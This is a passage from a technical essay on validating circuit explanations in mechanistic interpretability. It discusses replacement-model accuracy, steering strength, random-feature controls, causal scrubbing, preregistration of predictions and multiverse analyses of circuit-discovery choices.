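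The other test compared the local replacement model with the original. The researchers made the same small change in both, at one token position, and compared the effects at each later layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. One layer after the intervention, the similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4, which is the error expected if the two changes are equally large (2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4). At a similarity of 0.8, each change still has a component at right angles to the other that is 60 per cent as large as the change itself. Across other layers and kinds of change, the similarity one layer on was around 0.6 to 0.8.

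The errors compounded over later layers. The direction of the effects gradually became less accurate, while their size could become far off, particularly with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that normalisation causes the errors in size, because the original model rescales its activations as it runs, while the local replacement model keeps the scaling factors from the unmodified prompt. Per-layer transcoders were about as accurate in direction, but the errors of the largest ones built up slightly faster after several layers.

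The graph predicts nearby effects most accurately, but many of these are nearly guaranteed, so they do little to test a circuit story. Effects further away are more informative, but if an intervention doesn't have the predicted effect ten layers later, the story may be wrong or the replacement model may have drifted too far from the original. A sensible compromise is to predict the size of knock-on effects a few layers away, and only the direction or relative order of more distant ones.

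### Why steering has to be strong

Ameisen and colleagues often had to multiply the activations of a group of features by a negative factor to change the model's answer, though one might expect removing the group to be enough if it drives the answer. They suspect that the features do play the expected roles, but that the interventions capture the mechanism incompletely.

One possibility is that a supernode contains only part of what the model uses. Suppose a group carries a share *s* of some signal, and the analyst wants to cancel the whole signal by changing only that group. If effects simply add up, the steering factor must be

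M = 1 − 1/s

A group that carries half of the signal needs a factor of −1, and one that carries a sixth needs −5. So a factor of −5 can be reasonable, but it suggests that the analyst has found only a small part of the mechanism. If so, a weaker factor should be enough after the analyst adds the missing features to the group.

Constrained patching may also miss part of a group's effect, because it changes the group's writes only within the chosen range. If so, the factor needed should depend strongly on the range. Finally, features that were inactive before the intervention may become active in response and dampen its effect. An analyst can look for these features and suppress them as well.

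All three explanations are plausible, but an analyst can also use any of them to excuse a failed test. An analyst who finds no effect at −1 can always say that the group was incomplete and try −5, then −10. Unless the analyst checks that explanation, this amounts to making the factor more negative until the story passes. A very strong intervention can also change the answer just by disrupting the model, so the analyst should check whether the model still handles unrelated parts of the task.

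### Making the test harder

The most basic control is to repeat the intervention on random features. These should match the features in the story in number, layer and activation, so that the patches disturb the model by similar amounts. If the analyst tries ten layer ranges and five factors on the chosen features, they should also try all 50 combinations on the random features, then compare the best results from each set. Birardi and Paulo's test on state capitals did much of this, and its random features almost never produced the right capital.

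Features from a dictionary that has learned very little are also worth including. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites work on sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score doesn't prove that training found the features the model uses.

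Beating random features is still a fairly easy test to pass, because most random features have nothing to do with the prompt. *DifFRACT* used a tougher comparison in FLUX.1, an image generator that often draws a red stop sign when asked for a white one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red regions together with three other features, chosen either from the attribution graph or by one of three simpler rules. An annotator labelled 240 generated images per condition without knowing which condition each image came from.

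| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red feature and the three that most distinguish the prompt from a neutral one | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red feature and the three most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

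The graph's advantage over the best simple rule was only 5.4 percentage points and not statistically significant, though its features destroyed the object less often. The graph would probably have looked much more impressive if random features had been the only control. Damage to objects is unsurprising at a steering factor of −80, and counting it was essential because measuring only whether the red was gone would have favoured the rule that destroyed three-quarters of the objects.

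Fixing the settings removes another source of flexibility. An analyst can choose the factor and layer range on a few pilot prompts, write them down, and use them unchanged on new prompts. If different prompts need different settings, the analyst can instead fix a rule for choosing them, or publish the results for the full range of settings. Birardi and Paulo's success rate on state capitals fell by more than half with one default setting, which gives some idea of how much searching over settings can raise the success rate.

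The prediction can also be more demanding. In the example with A, B and C, a prediction that C will become less active is nearly guaranteed to hold, but a prediction that C will switch off completely would fail if B did nothing. The graph provides the numbers for such a prediction, so the analyst only has to decide how large an error would count against the story.

A circuit story should also include predictions about what an intervention will not change. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the graph shows one path from the name and another from the word "sport". Suppressing either path had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the other path, as expected of parallel paths.

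Predictions of no effect need care, because most interventions have no effect on most things. *DifFRACT* describes a feature that is active on the word "dog" and appears to suppress features for cats. Reversing it on prompts for a dog never produced a cat in 36 images. The researchers say the graph predicts this, since other features still represent the dog, but the result would be the same if the feature did nothing.

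To rule that out, the analyst has to show that the feature matters under other conditions. Suppressing the dog features alone, with a factor of −60, produced a cat in one of 36 images. Suppressing them with a factor of −20 while also reversing the cat-suppressing feature produced a cat in 13 of 36. This suggests that the cat-suppressing feature contributes, although the two experiments also differed in how strongly they suppressed the dog features, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppressing only the dog features with a factor of −20 would have made a cleaner comparison.

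Two features that look alike can provide an even sharper test. An Anthropic update in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features that both seem to mean "green". Feature A mainly promotes tokens for "green", but it connects to later features related to green as a hexadecimal colour code, used on web pages. Feature B connects to a wider range of features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The researchers predicted that Feature A should matter when someone asks for the hex value of green. When they steered it negatively, the model's answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

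An ordinary "green" feature might have had the same effect, so the natural control is to steer Feature B on the same question, and both features on a question about the colour of grass. If A changes only the hex code and B changes only the colour of grass, the label "green" is too broad for either.

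## Stating predictions before the test

A demanding intervention is more convincing if the analyst stated the expected result beforehand. Since 2020, interpretability researchers have proposed several ways to make analysts commit earlier. The proposals differ mainly in what the analyst must write down.

### From a slogan to a comparison

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) argued that interpretability research relied too heavily on intuition. One of its examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Other researchers had replaced a network's weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same map. The maps looked convincing because they emphasised edges, which people notice anyway, and many of the original studies had no baseline that could have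 exposed the problem.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps, using the example of neurons that respond selectively to one kind of input. The same steps can strengthen the acronym hypothesis.

| Strength | Leavitt and Morcos's hypothesis, in short | The acronym story at the same level |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work | The model builds the acronym from the words |
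| Weak | If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons | We should find features for first letters |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | Suppressing "say D_" should make "DAG" less likely |
| Strong | Removing curve neurons should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if the network relies more on directions spread across neurons, removing those should hurt more | Replacing "Digital" with "Medical" should give "MAG", unless we block the first-letter features; if the words promote whole acronyms directly, blocking should make little difference |

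A strong prediction specifies a rival explanation and a result that would favour that rival. Many circuit explanations are tested only against a weaker prediction, which counts a drop in the right output as success whatever caused it.

Leavitt and Morcos also warn that the available method may be unable to test a hypothesis. Removing neurons from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons, so in other work they changed the training instead. Similarly, researchers can't test a claim about how the model directs its attention if every intervention they plan freezes attention.

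### Letting the hypothesis choose the experiment

Even with a strong hypothesis, the analyst can pick a convenient intervention. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* removes much of this freedom by deriving the experiment from the hypothesis. The analyst writes down a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of what the model supposedly computes, and a mapping from the parts of the simpler graph to parts of the model. Under the hypothesis, any part of the model without a counterpart in the simpler graph is unimportant.

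Suppose a model receives three numbers and judges whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results and C doesn't matter. The first number is greater than 3 in both of the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, we can replace A's activation on one of these inputs with its activation on the other, and C's activation with its activation on any input, without affecting the model's performance.

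The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes every kind of swap the hypothesis allows, choosing the replacement inputs at random. It then compares the model's average loss (a measure of its error) with and without the swaps. If the loss rises, the hypothesis is incomplete or wrong.

In the proposed explanation of the acronym prompt, "Digital" matters only because it starts with D. If that is right, the model should still answer "DAG" when the features for "Digital" are replaced with those for "Dental". This prediction is risky because it fails if anything else about "Digital" matters. An analyst can avoid the risk by making a vaguer claim, but that claim would predict that fewer swaps will work, and readers can see how little it rules out.

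### How a false hypothesis can pass

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports tests on small artificial programs whose workings the researchers knew. In one test, a program added four digits in a particular order, and the researchers tried all 24 orders as hypotheses. Orders equivalent to the true one had a loss of about zero, and the loss grew as the hypotheses became more wrong.

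Other false hypotheses passed causal scrubbing perfectly. In the simplest case, a program is meant to compute the XOR of two bits but always returns the first. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and picks the first at random, which makes the output random too.

| Input | Right answer | Program's answer | Program's error | Average error after scrubbing |
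|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average loss doesn't change, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score even though the error changed on every input. This program is no better than guessing, but a false hypothesis can also get a perfect score with a better program. For example, a program might add up a list correctly and then add 2 by mistake. The last number in the list is always 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the program ignores it. Swapping that number leaves the error at 2 half of the time, reduces it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average is still 2, whereas random labels give an error of 6.

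The researchers recommend looking at the loss on each input. One commenter went further and proposed directly comparing the model's outputs before and after scrubbing. Another objected that this would penalise an explanation for failing to reproduce random interference that doesn't affect average performance. The first replied that this reasoning would let researchers dismiss real discrepancies as noise. The first commenter seems right about circuit stories, because a story about why the model answered "DAG" should account for that answer, not only for average performance.

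Causal scrubbing also can't test detail that the hypothesis leaves out. If one node in the simple graph is "sorts the list", the hypothesis passes whichever sorting algorithm the model uses. Similarly, a node called "works out the acronym" would pass however the model works it out. To test the first-letter step, the analyst has to give it its own node.

One commenter suggested thinking of causal scrubbing as a way to calculate a strong prediction from a hypothesis. Passing the test doesn't prove the hypothesis, because a false hypothesis can make a true prediction. But a failure is much harder to explain away, because the analyst's own hypothesis implied that the activation swaps would be harmless.

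### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) took a more traditional route in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They studied circuits made of attention heads, MLP layers and the connections between them, and wrote a formal null hypothesis for each property that an ideal circuit should have. Their three strict tests are:

- Equivalence: across many inputs, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
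- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit.

Two circuits hard-coded into small models passed all three tests. The four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models did less well. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed independence and minimality. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. Two well-known circuits in GPT-2 small, one that identifies who receives something in a sentence and one that chooses a later year, failed all three. Removing about half of the connections in the year circuit did not make it less faithful. All four circuits still did much better than random circuits of the same size.

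A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data fail to reject the null hypothesis, so testing on fewer prompts makes passing easier. Suppose the equivalence test allows a circuit to outperform the model on anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent of inputs. A circuit that outperforms the model on only two of ten prompts still passes, because a circuit with a true rate of 40 per cent would win on two or fewer about 17 per cent of the time. At 20 of 100 prompts, it would clearly fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a bad circuit. An analyst who uses them should fix the number of prompts in advance and show that it is large enough to detect a failure.

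The plan also has to specify how connections will be removed. For both GPT-2 circuits, when the researchers replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, removing the entire model appeared to do less damage than removing just the circuit. This odd pattern disappeared when they set the activations to zero.

### A result that would count against the claim

*Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, part of a set of standards called Mechanistic Validity, requires researchers to name a specific result that would disconfirm their claim, with a threshold, before they collect the data. Its example is the claim that the MLP in layer 8 of GPT-2 small is a main location for subject-verb agreement. The test swaps part of the model's internal state between inputs and measures how often the output changes as predicted. The claim is disconfirmed if the score on 200 held-out prompts does not beat a random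 direction by at least 0.10 in at least two of three random seeds.

This rules out several common evasions. "If the circuit doesn't generalise, we would revisit the claim" names no measurement and no threshold. "The circuit is real unless removing it has no effect" is too easy, because an analyst can always add more components until removing them does have an effect. If different methods may disagree, the researcher also has to say which one decides. A circuit tracer could specify, for example, that a per-layer transcoder decides whether an intermediate step exists. (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* does something similar for a concept, by setting two conditions for what counts as planning.)

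But a threshold can satisfy the criterion and still be too low. Almost any explanation involving "Digital" would predict that reversing it makes "DAG" at least 1 per cent less likely, so the plan also needs a rival explanation that would fail the test.

### Assumptions and audits

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions that connect an intervention to a causal claim. If changing one path changes the answer, it follows that the model normally uses that path only if the change didn't activate a dormant one. Lin and Liu propose that a paper should:

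1. say in the abstract whether its claim is causal;
2. name the strategy that supports a causal claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section;
4. test each core assumption, show how much the conclusion depends on it, or name a finding that would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

The acronym story assumes, among other things, that the three "Digital" features contain most of what the model uses from that word. If intervening on them has too little effect, this assumption is the first thing to check. Listing it before the test is much better than bringing it up afterward to excuse a failed prediction.

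To show that the problem is widespread, Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers, including an early one on circuits made of transcoder features. None had a dedicated section on assumptions, although six discussed them in part. By Lin and Liu's criteria, none included a full falsifiability test, although three had a partial one. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score, such as faithfulness, in place of stated assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person coded them, so the audit shows that these omissions occur in prominent work but not how common they are.

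In their follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which can't show whether the main text has such a section.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a public platform where researchers would collect critiques, replications and negative results, and gradually turn them into guidelines. Its examples show why a plan should state the choice of measure, although the paper does not aim to set specific rules. In an imagined audit, a study identifies the parts of a medical model that recognise heart attacks, using the probability of the label "urgent" as its only measure. The auditors recalculate the results using the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent". By this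 measure, several important parts have no effect or a negative one, so the auditors ask for a new study with preregistered measures.

Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool in which a language model reads an explanation of a circuit and checks it against a list. A toy example passed eight of the ten items and failed the two about random seeds and ties during pruning. Such a tool could catch many omissions, but it reads only the finished explanation, so it can't be used to check whether a prediction came before the result. Lan and colleagues suggest that a future auditing system could track when predictions were made, which would require a dated record to check against.

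### Four bars and what happened to them

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to analyse sequences of brackets and wrote a complete specification of how it worked. Before testing the specification, McCann set four thresholds it had to meet. McCann then applied the same thresholds to four more models, which were trained separately but shared the first model's input and output weights.

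| Bar | Threshold | Main model | Four other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in outputs (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | three passed, one missed |
| Difference in weights, after alignment | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.264 to 0.298 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured effects of changing components | above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured effects of removing components | above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

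On the main model, only the output threshold was a real test, and the specification failed it. McCann reports a near-miss, with an error of 0.000174, or 1.74 times the threshold, and traces most of it to the model's count of how deeply the brackets are nested. Without a threshold set in advance, it would have been easy to describe an error this small as excellent agreement.

The specification passed the weight bar because it was the trained model itself, with labels attached. The two high correlations resulted from a change of method. McCann had planned to predict the effects from gradients, which estimate how the output responds to a very small change. In three of the five training runs, these predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects. McCann then switched to integrated gradients, whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from small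 numerical errors. This made the test impossible to fail, although the threshold was still 0.99.

McCann says this and tells readers to treat those passes as checks on the code. But the paper describes a change to the training penalty as the project's only deviation from an earlier position piece. McCann also replaced the prediction method and the kind of specification, and used a tenth of the planned samples. All of these changes may have been reasonable, but they would have been easier to see in a table comparing the plan with what McCann did.

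McCann learned the most from the failures between models. The last two rows are the same measurement in that comparison, so they count as one failure. These failures led McCann to hypothesize that separately trained models compute the same function in internal coordinates rotated relative to each other. McCann tested this on nine public versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model. At most layers, a sparse autoencoder trained on one version did worse on another version's activations than guessing their average would. After a single fitted rotation, it explained 85 to 99 per cent of their variance.

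Rotation doesn't account for everything, because the best alignment still left the small models' weights about 280 times over the threshold. The bars made the failure clear, but McCann came up with the hypothesis afterward, so its support has to come from the later experiments.

### The case against preregistration

Researchers in natural language processing have debated whether their field should adopt preregistration, and three objections from that debate apply to circuit tracing.

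One objection to preregistration is that the purpose of circuit tracing is exploration. Nobody knows which features a graph will contain, so a plan written before tracing it would be nearly empty. This is a good reason not to preregister the graph, but an analyst can explore freely, settle on an explanation, and only then register a test of it on new prompts. Work that stops after exploration is still worth publishing if its authors call it exploratory.

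Lan and colleagues consider similar worries, that standards would be premature or restrict creativity, and reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. Lin and Liu expect some authors to fill in required sections without much thought, and want reviewers to distinguish substantive statements from boilerplate, which is probably the most a rule can achieve.

Analysts can change a plan after stating it. If a feature turns out to have the wrong label, or the planned steering factor makes the model produce nonsense, they can add a dated amendment and report what the original plan would have shown. A plan can also allow for some changes in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) has analysts declare the inputs and interventions their claim covers, then calculate error margins that remain valid if they check results as they go or stop early. They can also concentrate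 on suspected failures, as long as they reweight the results to match the original target.

Suppose each test gives a score between 0 and 1, and the analyst wants to know the average to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If the number of tests is fixed in advance, Asiaee's basic formula requires 738. If the analyst wants to be able to stop at any point, the simplest method gives a wider margin of about 0.11 after the same 738 tests. A more refined method needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. None of these methods helps if the analyst changes the target after seeing the results.

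A harder objection to answer is that an analyst can run the experiment before registering it. A secret clinical trial would take years, but an intervention on an open model takes seconds. The model is also deterministic, so the result for any given prompt is fixed before the analyst writes the plan. The plan is a real commitment only if the analyst doesn't yet know which prompts the test will use.

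Held-out prompts ensure that a prediction comes before its test if nobody chooses them until after registration. The analyst could register a list of words and a rule for combining them, then let a colleague or a later public lottery draw supply the random seed that selects the prompts. The analyst could still test similar prompts in private but could not pick the ones that happened to work, so a prediction that holds on the randomly selected prompts holds for that kind of prompt. Private testing does let the analyst discover which predictions are safe, so reviewers still have to ask whether a rival explanation would have predicted the same result.

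### What counts as a record

Authors sometimes say that a graph "predicted" the outcome of an intervention. A strong edge from "Digital" to "say D_" implies that suppressing the first should weaken the second. But a graph with hundreds of nodes implies thousands of such predictions, and the authors may have chosen which ones to mention after running the experiments. Readers also can't tell from a figure how large an error would count as a failure.

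A time-stamped file on the analyst's own computer is better, because it contains a specific prediction and a threshold. It helps the analyst catch their own hindsight bias, which may be enough for many projects. It is weak evidence for anyone else, since the analyst can alter the time stamp or write several files and show only the one whose prediction came true. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the file shows that it existed by the publication date, but doesn't reveal how many other files exist.

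An outside registry, such as the Open Science Framework, dates the plan and keeps a copy that the analyst can't quietly change. Registered plans are also easier to count, so a reader can ask what happened to the ones that weren't reported. A registry can't show that the analyst hadn't already run the experiment, so the rule for drawing new prompts matters as much as the date.

Any of these records fixes only one route through the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) deals with the routes that the analyst didn't take.

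### A preregistration for the acronym story

The published experiments on "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" both suggested the acronym explanation and provided the evidence for it, so a new test needs different prompts. The plan below keeps the word "Digital" and changes other words in the name, as in "The National Digital Energy Council (N", which the model should complete with "DEC". The plan's numbers are illustrative.

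| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Digital" activates features for saying D, which then help to produce the acronym |
| Rival | "Digital" promotes the whole acronym directly, and the first-letter features matter little |
| Features | The three "Digital" features, the six "say D_" features and the corresponding features for "Medical" and "Dental", all listed by layer and index number |
| Layers | 1 to 8, stopping before the first "say D_" feature |
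| Steering factor | 0 for "Digital"; the replacement features get the activation they have when their own word is in the same name |
| Attention | Free to change; a second run with frozen attention doesn't affect the verdict |
| Prompts | 40 names, with the last two words drawn at random from a registered list after registration |
| Exclusions | Names that the model gets wrong without any intervention, each replaced by the next draw |

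The analyst can use ten pilot names to find mistakes in the code and choose the settings, but these names don't count towards the result. The analyst should also use the pilot to confirm that the "say D_" features become less active when "Digital" is removed. This drop is almost guaranteed, so it checks the code but isn't evidence for the proposed explanation.

| Test | The story predicts | Counts against the story |
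|---|---|---|
| Replace "Digital" with "Medical" | D becomes M and the other letters stay the same in at least 24 names | This happens in fewer than 12 names |
| Make the same replacement, but hold the "say D_" and "say M_" features at their original values | M appears in at most a third as many names as before | M appears in more than two-thirds as many |
| Replace "Digital" with "Dental" | The acronym stays the same in at least 34 names | It stays the same in fewer than 24 |
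| Replace "Digital" with "Medical" and measure the features for the second letter | Their average activation changes by less than 20 per cent | It changes by more than 50 per cent |
| Instead of the "Digital" features, change random ones matched for number, layer and activation | M appears in at most 2 names | M appears in more than 6 |

The second test alone can refute the story. If M still appears after the analyst blocks the first-letter features, then "Digital" can affect the answer without them, and the rival is the better explanation. The story doesn't predict that M will disappear completely, because the original graph also has direct edges from the words to the output. If the first test fails, the claim that these features supply the first letter has already failed, and too few acronyms will have changed for the second test to be very informative.

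The "Medical" test changes the same features over the same layers as the "Dental" test, so it also guards against features that pass the "Dental" test but do nothing. If the random features also produce M, the "Medical" result means very little.

The threshold of 24 separates good explanations from bad ones fairly well. If the replacement's true success rate on such names is 75 per cent, it will reach 24 about 99 per cent of the time. If the rate is 30 per cent, it will reach 24 less than once in 10,000 attempts. These figures assume that the names are independent, which they probably aren't, since they all use the same "Digital" features. A serious version of the plan would therefore repeat the test with other words.

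The "Digital" features also write to layers after 8. The intervention leaves those writes in place, so they will keep favouring D and make the "Medical" prediction harder to pass. The analyst accepts this difficulty by registering the range, and can't cite it afterwards to excuse a failure.

The analyst reports results between the two thresholds as inconclusive and doesn't keep raising the steering factor to make the test pass. If the analyst suspects that a missing feature caused the failure, the next plan should specify that feature and use new names.

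## Measuring how much the conclusion depends on the analyst's choices

A preregistered test gives the result for one set of choices. Another analyst could have registered a different transcoder or pruning threshold for equally good reasons and reached a different conclusion. A multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues introduced in psychology in 2016, measures how often this would happen. Researchers run the analysis under every defensible combination of choices (each called a specification) and report all the results.

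Nobody appears to have published a multiverse analysis of attribution graphs. The largest related study, which covers an older kind of circuit analysis, shows how the method works and how its headline figure can mislead.

### The flip rate

Suppose ten analyses of the same behaviour lead to three different claims. Five analyses support claim A, three support B and two support C. The flip rate is the chance that two analyses picked at random give different claims:

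F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here *n* is the number of analyses that support a given claim, and *N* is the total number of analyses. The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 28/90 = 0.69. Half of the analyses support the most common claim.

Both numbers are worth reporting because the flip rate can change while A's share stays at half. If the other five analyses all supported B, the flip rate would fall to 0.56. If they supported five different claims, it would rise to 0.78. The number of possible claims also limits the flip rate. With three claims, ten analyses have a flip rate of at most 0.73, reached when they are spread as evenly as possible, so 0.69 is close to the maximum.

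The flip rate F counts every specification equally, but real analysts mostly keep the default settings, so F is not the chance that two of them would disagree. F also depends on which specifications the researchers include. If they added ten more and all ten supported A, F would drop from 0.69 to 0.43. They therefore have to defend their list of specifications as well as the result.

### Would two auditors file the same explanation?

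Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026) starts from the EU's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. If a company files an explanation based on a circuit, a second auditor with the same model and tools should reach a compatible explanation. Mahale tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the model should complete with "Mary".

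The study tested edge-based circuit discovery methods, which score the connections between a model's own attention heads and MLP layers over many prompts, then keep the highest-scoring ones. Unlike attribution-graph methods, they don't use transcoders, feature labels or supernodes. The study's percentages therefore don't apply to circuit stories based on attribution graphs, although its procedure could be used to test them.

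Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from published software. For each choice, the last column below gives the flip rate that remains if everyone agrees on that one choice.

| Choice | Options | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for evaluating the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| What replaces a removed activation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective used to score the edges | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold that sets the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
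| How to corrupt the prompts for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

One of the seven objectives crashed every time because of a software bug, which left 15,840 specifications. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim.

A fixed program converted each circuit into a standard statement of its size and whether it lies mainly in the early, middle or late layers. The specifications produced nine different statements. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs of specifications that gave different statements, was 73.2 per cent, and the maximum for nine statements is about 89 per cent. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the specifications, was that the behaviour depends on a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next, from 28.5 per cent, was that it depends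 on a small circuit mainly in the late layers. These two statements contradict each other about which layers the behaviour mainly depends on, and nearly a quarter of all possible pairs of specifications produced this contradiction.

Before running the study, Mahale set 20 per cent as the flip rate that would count as unstable. Mahale also proposed that a claim is fit to file only if it holds in at least 80 per cent of specifications, or more if the regulator is stricter. No version of the claim reached 80 per cent, and only a very coarse one, with just two possible statements, came close, at 73 per cent.

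Agreeing on the metric helps most, but the flip rate is still 59.4 per cent. The table may understate what standardisation could achieve, because it only shows the effect of fixing one choice at a time. Most of the variation in circuit size (79 per cent) came from the interaction between how the analyst corrupts the prompts and what replaces the removed activations, so fixing both could help much more than fixing either alone.

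### Much of the disagreement is about size

The two most common statements can both be true of the same ranking of edges. Suppose the ten strongest edges are mostly in the late layers, near the output, and the next several thousand are mostly in the early layers. An analyst who keeps ten edges will report a small, late circuit, while one who keeps 10,000 will report a large, early circuit that contains the first one.

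Of the specifications, 2,492 produced circuits with ten edges and 2,067 produced circuits with 10,000. This difference in size distorts the study's measure of overlap, the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges two circuits share by the number that appear in either. A ten-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge circuit scores only 0.001, and pairs of these two sizes make up 18 per cent of the total. The median score of 0.04 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the circuits have almost nothing in common.

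Mahale recognised the problem and recalculated the flip rate, leaving size out of the statement and comparing only circuits with the same number of edges. This reduced the rate from 73.2 to 27.1 per cent, which is still above the 20 per cent threshold.

The 27.1 per cent average probably understates disagreement among small circuits, because it includes circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which all led to the same statement. That agreement is weak evidence, since 5,000 edges chosen at random also touch every part of the model and lead to a single statement. The study's figures for each size imply that circuits with up to 2,000 edges, which a person might hope to read, disagreed with others of the same size about 45 per cent of the time.

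The discovered circuits still contain real information. At ten edges, random circuits disagreed 73 per cent of the time and discovered circuits 45 per cent. Across all sizes, after controlling for size, the figures were 42.3 and 27.5 per cent. Without this control, the discovered circuits had looked less stable than random ones.

The discarded specifications are another reason for caution. The metric that measures how much performance falls when the circuit is removed almost always yielded a circuit, while the other three failed to yield one 63 to 78 per cent of the time. The first metric therefore supplied 52 per cent of the claims instead of the planned 25 per cent, so the overall flip rate disproportionately reflects that metric.

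The program that writes the statements also affects the result. Mahale designed it by hand, but fixed it in advance and tried other cut-offs for size, which gave flip rates between 70 and 77 per cent. A program that described what the components do, rather than where they are, might give a very different figure. Adding specifications can lower the flip rate, as in the example with ten analyses, so the measured rate isn't necessarily a lower bound, although Mahale calls it one because the software lacks some published methods.

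I would worry most about whether all the specifications are defensible.

The smallest circuits got about half of the examples right, while the largest got 95 per cent. A careful analyst would probably reject a circuit that fails half the time, and disagreement among failed circuits reveals little about how the model works. A stricter multiverse would include only circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour well.

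### When different choices ask different questions

Researchers had noticed the effect of such choices before anyone ran a multiverse. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-examined the best-known circuit for the same task. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 per cent of the gap between GPT-2's scores for the right and wrong names. Miller and colleagues varied whether they removed whole components or single connections from the rest of the model, whether they replaced activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and whether they did so at every token position or only at some. Depending on the combination, the percentage could exceed 100 or fall below zero. A negative percentage means that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher score.

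Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. Averaging the margins first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100 per cent of the full model's margin. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent.

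Some of these disagreements are legitimate. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection looks unnecessary if its activation is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but it looks essential if the activation is set to zero, because that removes the positions. Both results are right, and the choice between them depends on whether the analyst counts working out the positions as part of the task.

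A multiverse analysis should therefore include only specifications that address the same question. Two of the seven replacement methods in Mahale's study do not use the corrupted prompts, so some of its flips may be between answers to different questions. But agreeing on the method reduced the flips by only three percentage points, so this is unlikely to be their main cause.

### Noise and multiple explanations

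Two analysts can also ask the same question with the same settings and get different circuits because they used different prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found that the effect of a connection in GPT-2 small typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. With a fast approximation that many circuit-discovery tools use, the variation was larger than the average.

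They then drew 100 new samples from the same set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and used each sample to search for a circuit. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the index reaches 0.8 under resampling.

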